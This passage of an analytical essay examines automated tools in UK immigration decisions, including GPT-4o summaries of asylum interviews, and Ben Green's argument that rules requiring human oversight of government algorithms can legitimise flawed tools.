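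The second tool covers people who must wear a GPS ankle tag while on immigration bail. Privacy International reports that it can calculate a "harm score", which sets the minimum time before someone may exchange the tag for a device that is not fitted to the body. At the regular reviews, officials can accept or reject the tool's recommendation but have little wider discretion. If the score fixes the minimum period without review, it is hard to see what the official oversees at that stage. Privacy International similarly argues that this amounts to a decision by automated processing alone.

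Migrants have little chance of finding out how the rules apply to them. In *Home Office* (2024), the ICO decided that the department could withhold parts of IPIC's rules because disclosure would harm immigration control. A tribunal has dismissed an appeal for more information about the criteria used to choose which marriages to investigate as possible shams. Agencies have a reason for some secrecy, since people who know an exact threshold can adapt to it. This does not justify hiding from people that a tool was used in their case, and Privacy International found that people subject to IPIC were not told.

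In October 2026, *New report*, from the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, described these tools as part of a wider move to use AI across the immigration system in "near total secrecy". The tools it lists include facial recognition, age estimation for asylum seekers, and red or green flags for suspected sham marriages. The list shows how many kinds of recommendation an official may now receive, but not how often the tools cause wrong decisions. The group campaigns against much of this use of AI.

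Two newer tools resemble the interview summaries planned for US government hiring. One uses the language model GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews, and the other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions and policy for particular countries. Open Rights Group says the first was fully introduced in April 2026 and the second in July 2025, and warns that both can leave out facts that matter to a decision. In the Home Office's own evaluation of the pilots, published in 2025, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, so the team removed them. The remaining summaries saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes each.

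As with the hiring summaries, if a summary leaves out a threat to the applicant's life, the caseworker has nothing to overrule, so even a duty to explain both choices would not reveal the omission. EU rules might not help much. According to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, tools that produce neutral summaries for the file, without judging credibility or suggesting outcomes, can escape high-risk classification. An omission can affect an asylum decision as much as a poor credibility score, and the official is less likely to notice it.

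### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, argues that they can. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials may overrule the software, and others require officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green first argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect, because they over-rely on algorithms in some cases and wrongly overrule them in others.

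His second claim is that oversight rules therefore legitimise tools that an agency should not be using. A lie detector that would be unacceptable on its own seems tolerable once a guard makes the final decision, even if nobody has shown that she can catch its mistakes. The rules also move responsibility from the people who chose the tool to the person who has to use it, as in Elish's crumple zone. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher, similarly complained in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

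Defenders of oversight can reply that the evidence is more mixed than Green's first claim suggests. American hotline workers were less likely to follow a child-abuse risk score when a glitch had made it wrong, and human review improved an algorithm's decisions in another child-protection experiment. In both settings, workers had information that the software lacked. An official can also listen to an explanation that no designer foresaw, and the person affected has someone to argue with and a decision to appeal. Keeping the tool without the official would take these protections away. EU law will also require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and meet accuracy standards, so oversight is not the only safeguard.

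This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish human review, but Green does not want that. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. Article 14's requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" could support a similar test if regulators asked for results rather than training certificates.

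Oversight has a reasonable chance of working if the official can check the reason for a flag against a document. If the flag rests on a score for facial movements or vocal pitch, she can only look for separate evidence, and Green's objection is much harder to answer. To answer it, an agency could plant known false flags among real ones and count how many its officials caught under a normal workload. If they caught few, the agency would have to redesign the job or give up the tool, and another warning about automation bias would not be enough.
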